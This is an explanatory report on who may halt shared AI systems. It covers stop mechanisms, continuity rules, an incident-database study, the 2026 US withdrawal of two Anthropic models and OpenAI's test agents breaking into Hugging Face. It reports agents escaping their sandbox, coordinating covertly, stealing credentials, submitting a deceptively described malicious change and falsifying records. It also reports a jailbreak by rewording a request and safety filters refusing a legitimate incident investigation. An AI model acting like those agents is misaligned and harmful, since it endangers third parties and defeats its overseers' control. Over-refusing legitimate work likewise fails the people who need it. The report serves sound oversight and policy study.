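# Who may shut down a shared AI system when the people in charge cannot be reached

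## The problem and the terms it needs

A shared AI system is one that several organizations or countries develop, host, operate or use. One company may train the model, another may run it in its data centers, and public services in two or three countries may depend on its output. Because such a system can do damage, someone needs the authority to stop it, meaning the recognized right to order it halted. Deciding who may pause, shut down or destroy it is hard even when everyone is available, and harder when the people meant to decide are absent, cut off or in dispute.

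Suppose two neighboring countries use one model to balance the load on their electricity grids. A company in the first country trained it, and a cloud firm runs it on servers in the second. At three in the morning, an alarm shows that the model is sending switching commands nobody requested. The emergency plan lists the developer's head of safety, who does not answer the phone. The cloud firm's night engineer could halt the servers in minutes. Either grid operator could disconnect its own control room. An official in the second country believes she could order the cloud firm to act, though she has never tried. None of them knows whether the others would accept their decision, and wrongly shutting the model down or wrongly leaving it running could black out a city.

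### Who can physically stop what

The AI system in this example is an agent, which means it acts through tools such as databases, email accounts and industrial controls. An agent has two parts. The model only produces output, including requests like "open this breaker". An ordinary program around the model carries out those requests, using the passwords and digital keys it holds. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) concludes from this split that even if a model's output resists a shutdown, someone can still stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection.

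Different parties hold these controls, and each control affects only part of the system. The table is based on Perez's list of the places where someone can interrupt an agent, grouped here by who is in charge of them.

| Who | What they can halt | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's output and the servers that answer requests to it | The surrounding program, and instructions the model has already issued |
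| Organization using the model | The program's access to its tools, and often the program's own server | The model, for every other customer; the program may also find another route to the same tool |
| Cloud host | The servers it rents out | Anything that someone restarts on another firm's servers |
| Power supplier or data center | Electricity to the machines on one site | Copies on other sites; the cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators need |
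| The state | Sales of advanced chips, and whatever it can order the others to halt | Chips already installed, and firms beyond its jurisdiction |

Nothing listed in the table undoes what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or making payments. In the grid example, an open breaker stays open until someone closes it.

All of this assumes that the system runs in known buildings. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system inside data centers as relatively straightforward, but says it may be infeasible once the system has spread to personal computers. The last resorts it lists for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Such measures would need a government behind them and would hurt many people who had never used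 the system.

### From slowing to deletion

"Stopping" covers a range of actions. The mildest is slowing the system down so that it handles fewer requests a minute and people have time to check them. A pause goes further and stops all answers, but everything stays loaded and ready to resume. Cutting off users takes the service away from some or all of them until someone restores their access. Powering down switches off the machines. The most serious step is deleting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

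Every step milder than deletion is reversible because the weights survive. A person with restart authority, the recognized right to order a stopped system back into operation, can then bring the model back. Deleting the last copy of the weights is irreversible, and the developer would have to train a new model.

That line describes the software, but a pause may permanently harm a patient or a factory that depends on the software much earlier, while an engineer can still reverse the pause with one command. Perez compares some AI systems to a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in a set order because an abrupt halt can release the pressure and heat that the running process contains. In one of his scenarios, a misaligned agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity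 returns only over days.

Deletion is also very hard for outsiders to check. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the models it had developed with its users' biometric data and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez points out that such an order depends on trusting the firm, because anyone can copy weights quickly and further training can make a derived model hard to recognize. This makes deletion a bad choice for someone acting overnight while the people in charge cannot be reached. A mistake cannot be corrected if the deleted copy was the last one, and the danger remains if other copies exist.

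### Ability, legal power and acceptance

People often confuse three things that can belong to three different parties: the ability to stop a system, the legal power to order it stopped, and acceptance by those who share the system that the person who decided was entitled to. The night engineer has the ability. The official may have the legal power, at least over servers in her own country. Neither can be sure that the first country will accept the stop rather than treat it as sabotage. If it doesn't accept the stop, it may start a copy somewhere else.

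A shutdown control is dangerous if people without authority can use it. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Perez also warns that the party with legal authority may lack the technical means to shut a system down, and that the party that first notices the danger may have neither the authority nor the means.

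A shutdown that works is legitimate only if it meets three conditions. First, the person who orders it must have a legal basis for doing so, such as a statute, a license condition or a contract clause. Second, the parties that share the system must have consented beforehand, because there is no time to ask them in an emergency and afterwards each will judge the shutdown by its results. Third, someone else must review the order afterwards, with the power to lift it and to hold the person who gave it to account.

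A stop can pass one of the three tests and fail the others. If the cloud firm's terms of service let it suspend any customer, its engineer has a legal basis for halting the grid model, but two governments that never read those terms have hardly consented to a private employee making decisions about their electricity supply. Prior consent matters most when the named decision-maker is missing, because it is the only one of the three that lets a substitute know in advance that the other parties will support the decision. It is also the hardest to get, because each party has to accept that a foreigner or a company may one day switch off something it needs.

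### Substitutes and shared keys

Governments have had to solve the problem of decision-makers who cannot be reached in their own offices. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), the US emergency agency's rules for keeping federal departments working through a disaster.

An *order of succession* is a list, fixed in advance, of who takes over an office when its holder cannot act. For example, when a head teacher falls ill, the deputy runs the school. FEMA's definitions include an "out of area successor", a person with decision-making power who works far from headquarters and from the others on the list, so that one flood or blackout does not make everyone unreachable.

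*Delegation of authority* is narrower. It is a written grant that lets a named person use specified powers of an office without holding that office, as when a parent signs a form allowing a grandparent to consent to a child's medical treatment. FEMA requires such documents to state when the authority takes effect and ends, its limits, and whether the recipient may pass it on. It also encourages departments to name a position instead of an individual, since individuals change jobs. *Pre-delegation* is delegation made before a crisis that takes effect only if stated conditions arise. For example, the grandparent's form might apply only if both parents are abroad and neither answers the phone. A tired person must be able to verify the conditions at night, so "if the director has not answered three calls in fifteen minutes" is better than "if the director is unavailable," which people could dispute.

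*Devolution* transfers a whole organization's essential functions to another team or place when the usual one cannot carry them out. If fire closes an ambulance call center, the center in the next county takes its calls.

Other arrangements set how many people an act requires. Under a *two-person rule*, two authorized people must take part, so neither can act alone. Some safe-deposit boxes, for example, open only with both the customer's key and the bank's key. In its glossary, NIST, the US standards agency, defines *two-person control* as also requiring each person to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure, which matters because a second person who turns a key on request adds little protection.

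Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces the two-person rule to the protection of money and valuables, although films have tied it to missile launches. He also describes how it failed in 1983, when robbers at a warehouse near Heathrow Airport learned from an insider which two guards held the keys and combinations to the vault. They poured a flammable liquid over both men and left with three tons of gold. The rule protects against one dishonest employee far better than it protects against someone who can threaten both keyholders.

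If two people must approve halting an AI system, either can block the stop by sleeping through the call. *NIST SP 800-53*, the standards agency's catalog of security controls as reproduced by G5 Cybersecurity, recommends dual approval to guard against insider threats but advises organizations to weigh its risks where the public needs an immediate response.

*Threshold approval*, or k-of-n, eases the difficulty by letting any k of n keyholders authorize an act, as when any two of a club's five committee members may sign a check. If each keyholder answers the phone on nine nights out of ten, independently of the others, a rule that requires two particular people fails on 19 nights in 100, while one that requires any two of five fails on about one night in 2,200. That low failure rate depends largely on the assumption of independence, because a phone network failure would make all five unreachable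 at once.

Under a *default to stop*, the system pauses unless someone shows in time that it doesn't need to, so nobody has to phone the people in charge first. Some trains work similarly, braking automatically when the driver releases a pedal. But every missed check interrupts a service people may depend on.

### Four questions and 1,213 incidents

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that designing any way to stop a system comes down to four questions: what people can technically interrupt and at what risk, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in deciding that the evidence is good enough. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator. Anyone may press the red button, the hazard is in plain view, and no expertise is needed. Yet in February 2026, when an escalator at a subway station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing,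 riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. With a shared AI system, each answer is disputed or split among several parties, and there is even less reason to expect that someone will act.

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near-harms from AI, to study how often AI systems are stopped. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. Both models worked from the same summaries and news reports, and neither saw the other's answers. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system, whether anything could have stopped it, and, if no means of stopping it existed, what was missing. Where the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled the rest by rules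 he had set in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest.

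Of the 972 cases that were not stopped, 340 had an available stop that someone could have used. In the other 632, a stop was possible but the means or the authority for it did not exist. The 340 are the closest match to cases where the people in charge cannot be reached, though they include inaction for any reason. Among the 632, Perez found that 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Missing technology was more common than missing authority in cases of physical harm (51 to 13) and in cases where systems acted with little supervision (30 to 5).

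The 80 percent figure describes the database fairly reliably, since it is 82.6 percent on the 677 incidents that both models classified identically. It is a poor guide to AI in general, because a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news.

The finding about missing legal authority is weaker. The two models agreed in only 60 percent of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, and when Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. One of his rules automatically counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Reversing the 78 cases in which that rule settled a disagreement could lower the legal share from 80 to 68 percent. The rule's full effect is probably larger, since Claude cited it in explaining 331 of the 506 legal gaps.

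The reversal for autonomous systems is based on 35 incidents, and Perez had not planned this breakdown in advance. Of the 30 technical gaps among them, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, the kind of system a cloud host's night engineer would be trying to stop.

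## The US order of June 2026 to withdraw two Anthropic models

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreigners from using two models it had released three days earlier, and by that night no customer anywhere could use them. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the first time the United States had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Everyone who had to decide was at work and had a telephone, but officials reportedly needed more than an hour to reach Anthropic's chief executive. The two sides give different accounts of what happened next, and lawyers doubt that the order covered most of the people who lost access.

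Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organizations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with filters meant to block its use for hacking. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets around such filters. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test the filters before the release.

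### From Amazon's warning to the loss of access

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which also supplies it with computing power. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known weaknesses, added some flaws of their own, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. It refused, but they got past the filter by asking it to "fix this code" instead.

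Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives a different account, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called them between then and Friday morning.

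Bessent, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff held an emergency meeting, according to DigitalToday, a Korean news site citing Politico. Officials tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and got through after about 75 minutes. About six senior officials took part in the three calls that followed. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and posed no serious threat. The National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings, and the officials decided they had enough evidence. One of them told Axios that they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

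A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which required a license before any foreigner could access either model. By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5. Some later summaries, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attribute the 90-minute deadline to the letter. It more likely came from the call, since the service ran for more than four hours after the letter arrived.

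### Seventy-five minutes

DigitalToday gives neither a clock time nor a reason for the wait to reach Amodei, and the figure comes only from Politico's reporting. If the figure is right, the wait probably made little difference. The officials reached him, and they imposed the controls after he refused to withdraw the models and Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision. Their later complaints to reporters were about his answer and the company's attitude.

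A couple of weeks before the order, US officials had threatened export controls over a foreign organization's access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, add that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

Reporters have not established whether anyone else at Anthropic had the authority to agree to a pause without Amodei, or whether officials asked. Other executives joined him in talks with the government, and staff switched both models off within five hours of the letter, so people at the company were clearly able to carry out a pause. Their authority would have mattered a great deal if the wait had fallen inside the 90-minute deadline, because Anthropic would then have had fifteen minutes to decide whether to pause a product that, by its own count, it had deployed to hundreds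 of millions of people.

A deputy with written authority to pause the models would have removed that risk, but would not have settled the argument, because Amodei answered and said no, and an order of succession is for when an executive doesn't answer. When Anthropic brought the models back, it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Somebody should now see a warning at any hour, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement who may withdraw a model in response.

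### What each side says happened

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic complains that it got a deadline without details. In its statement that night, the company said the letter did not specify the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

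Part of this conflict is about wording. Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, so he must have known roughly what worried the officials, even if they never showed him why they considered it serious. The order of events is harder to reconcile. Officials describe hours of pleading before the ultimatum, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in how the day's events are seen.

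The White House may have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Albergotti (2026), *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did influence the decision, Amodei spent the day addressing the jailbreak while another of the White House's reasons went unanswered.

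The evidence about the jailbreak itself favors Anthropic. Sacks spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon", but when Anthropic repeated the work, several less capable models found the same flaws in the code. Every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the single demonstration attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it showed the report, also told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

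None of that was settled on Friday afternoon, and a pause can be undone. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi denies that there was any jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

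New rules usually require public notice and comment. To move faster, the bureau can send one company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

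Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in California gives controlled designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without permanent US residence, the engineer has legally exported the designs to India.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited in his letter. One, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets the bureau require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept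 Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter was to stay in force until the bureau sent another one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this framework plausible on its face. Export law covers intangible information, and model weights fit the definition of technology well. Mayer Brown adds that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for the finding of a military-intelligence risk. How far the government's power extends depends on what exactly it is controlling, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

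| What the government controls | Whom that would shut out | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Anthropic's own foreign staff, since the weights never leave its servers | Best of the three |
| Dangerous answers from the model | Foreign users who receive information needed for cyberattack tools | Arguable, though the letter mentions no particular answers or tools |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

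The letter's practical effect depended on the last row, to which lawyers have raised several objections. A person using Fable 5 types a request and gets a reply, but does not see the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore finds it a considerable stretch to say that Anthropic has "released" its technology to that person. The bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The provision on military intelligence concerns listed countries, while Lutnick's letter also applied to Canadians and Britons.

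The government could respond by pointing to distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. If a rival can copy much of a model by questioning it often enough, giving access to the model begins to look like disclosing it. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

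Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, went further after reading the letter. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky* quotes his view that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the connection through which other programs use a model.) If he was right, Anthropic could have kept serving the public and locked out only some of its own employees, but it would have had to rely on that reading on a Friday evening and risk criminal penalties if the reading was wrong.

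### Why everyone lost access

The order covered foreign citizens, including those inside the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign citizens, so it could be certain of complying only by turning both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

Rozenshtein points out that a control such as the ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

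Allied governments had no agreement under which they could demand reasons or a review, so they could do little except ask. Britain spent the weekend seeking an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (2026). A British institute had tested Fable's filters before release, and a member of parliament said British hospitals were already trying the model, but Britain still had no say. The European Union had negotiated for weeks over Mythos. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

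Users could do somewhat more. About 80 security executives and researchers signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A lawyer quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* made the most practical suggestion, which was that companies should include the loss of an AI model in their continuity plans, as they would any other interruption. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 could switch to an older model that same night if someone had already tested the older model on the same work.

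### The return of the models

Senior Anthropic technical staff traveled to Washington over the weekend and were due to meet Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Lutnick then led further meetings on the sidelines of the G7 summit in France, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

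The government first relaxed the order on June 26, for Mythos 5 only. The public version, which had more safeguards, stayed off. Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. The terms, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

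Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign partners because Anthropic was still working out with the government which of them could have it.

Anthropic says that in the meantime it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model. The filter also blocks harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google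 and others, because companies and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

Anthropic presents these commitments as its own, and it is unclear how far Lutnick insisted on them. The filter addressed the original complaint, but the promises of early access went well beyond it and gave the government a larger role in future releases than it had on June 9.

### Legal basis, consent and review

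The order meets the legal basis condition better than the other two conditions for a legitimate shutdown, but only partly. Lutnick had a statute and an established type of letter, but he used them for something that his department's published opinions placed outside export control.

Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block a dangerous model, which makes the question of prior consent more awkward for Anthropic than its protests suggest. He attached conditions, including third-party assessment and protection against political favoritism. In its objection on June 12, Anthropic likewise accepted that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it said that this order was none of those things.

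The worry about favoritism was reasonable because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was fighting that label in court. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. The allied governments had not given their consent.

The government gave its fullest reply in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, appeared before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said no other department had reviewed the order because a letter of this kind, unlike an ordinary license application, does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments. He also denied that Jassy's warning had decided the matter, saying, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had evaluated the risk itself and that the Commerce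 Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for that work. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's report that researchers at the same center tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Review was the weakest of the three. A court could have lifted the order, but Commerce withdrew it a week after the customer sued. Until then, only Commerce had the authority to restart the models it had stopped, and its letter had no end date. Just Security urged Commerce to say publicly what Anthropic had to do to satisfy it. Members of Congress could not question Kessler until about two weeks after the models were back. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure in advance, as bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act try to do. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.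 When asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

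## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Authority was much simpler here than in the dispute over Anthropic's models, because OpenAI owned the models behind the agents, ran the test and controlled the computers the agents started from. Its staff could have ended the test whenever they chose. They noticed signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but each time testing either continued or soon resumed.

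The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters it puts on its public models, to measure the most they could do. It tried to confine each agent to an isolated virtual computer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and helped one another through an improvised message board on an OpenAI server. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

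### Three warnings before the break-in

The late May warning came from an internal team, which saw an agent using a message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. A shared server supplied the agents with software, and responders saw that the agents were also using it as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

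OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives no reason for that advice. Scanning a network may have looked like normal behavior in a hacking test. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until the following week.

Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. On July 5, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they closed the weaknesses they knew about and started a rebuilt server. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board.

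OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and one team had seen agents using such a board in May. The leaders lacked this information, so they could reasonably take the problem for a faulty server. If they had known, they would have had to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, which they could not have learned by rebuilding the server.

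The restart was probably a worse mistake than the advice of June 27. By July 7 the staff knew that agents had taken over a server, and the tests had already stopped, so waiting longer would only have delayed some research. OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart. An order of succession would not have helped, because nobody was missing and a deputy would have known as little as the leaders did.

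### What Hugging Face could stop

The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13. Nobody at OpenAI knew about it at the time, so nobody there made a decision about it. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, but had not turned it on for these tests.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted alarms detected the attack. Its staff removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but said the company did not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face had the right to defend its own servers but had no power over the agents, which were running on OpenAI's machines, and it did not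 know whom to call.

OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its systems before the two companies made contact. METR's findings suggest that the attack was already fading. Many of the agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, had ended by the morning of July 12 for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13, which protected its own systems, as a grid operator might protect its control room by disconnecting it, but did not stop the agents elsewhere. Those still running turned back to OpenAI's own research network and by July 19 had administrator control of a group of machines there.

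Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack because the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its requests to analyze the attack records. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran a model with openly available weights on their own computers. A company that plans to rely on AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the AI will do the work.

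On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They realized this on July 20, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

### Ten days to stop every copy

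On July 19, an alert about unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network led the company to the agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. On July 20 they blocked any further runs of the test, disabled the parts of the server that acted as the message board, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and cut the research machines' network access. OpenAI told the public the next day.

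OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By July 23, staff reported they had shut down all work using that family of research models and locked away the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On July 29, staff found one more saved version from the same family, still in light use, and shut it down. OpenAI had full authority over its own machines and still needed ten days from the alert to find the last known version. Several organizations sharing a system would first have to agree on what counts as a copy.

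OpenAI encrypted the model's weights instead of deleting them, which preserved the evidence and left the decision reversible. It also barred its own researchers from using the model. METR's investigators could not query it either, so they had to work from records of what it had done.

The June 27 alert came on a Saturday, and the July 5 and July 19 alerts came on Sundays. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing for any of its decisions, but a plan that works only in office hours would not have covered any of the three alerts.

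### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a new rule on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

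The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. For the newer and more capable Astra models, it covers any use with tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. In July, more than 50 agents joined the new message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message.

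On June 27, the run would continue unless someone made a case for ending it. The new rule makes stopping the default. Doubt is enough to pause a run, and responders do not have to find a senior executive or prove that the danger is real. The decision is also easier for a junior employee, who can point to the rule when a research team complains about losing a night's work. The rule's weakness is that the agents keep running until a person carries out the pause.

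The rule might have changed the decision of June 27. The responders had confirmed that the scanning was real, so the rule, read strictly, would have required them to pause the run. But it applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI might not have classed network scanning as one. A responder could also dismiss a correct alarm as "false" because the activity looked harmless. To prevent this, OpenAI would need to define a false alarm as one where the reported activity did not happen or someone had approved it in advance.

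OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is stronger evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of July than that they would catch a new kind of misbehavior.

### When nobody answers

If nobody responds to the page, the agents carry on. OpenAI said in its August 26 technical report that it was still working on a way to end tests automatically when the people it pages do not respond quickly. Until that works, someone must still be reached to stop a test, although under the rule that person can be junior.

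The rule does not cover who may restart a paused run, even though the break-in came immediately after the restart of July 7. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and planned to define who decides on pauses, isolation and restoration. Restarting should be harder than pausing. Any responder can reasonably pause a run on incomplete information, but whoever restarts it should first have to read every earlier warning about the same agents, including those that other teams handled.

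How well the rule works will also depend on how often alarms are false, and OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate when it announced the rule. It estimated only that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, which leaves out losses from interrupted work. If most of the severe alarms are false, responders will come to expect false alarms and may clear new ones too quickly.

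### AI systems as investigators

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They found that it was often unreliable. It once overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records.

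The AI analyst also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of the analyst lying but could not rule it out. METR also found that about 7 percent of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, all of them apparently small trials.

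METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analyst's errors, but that nobody could have done the same work in six days without AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who did most of the analysis, concluded that no good methods yet exist for overseeing large groups of cooperating agents. Semafor treated the incident as a real-world test of the idea that people can rely on AI to counter AI, and one in which the idea fell short.

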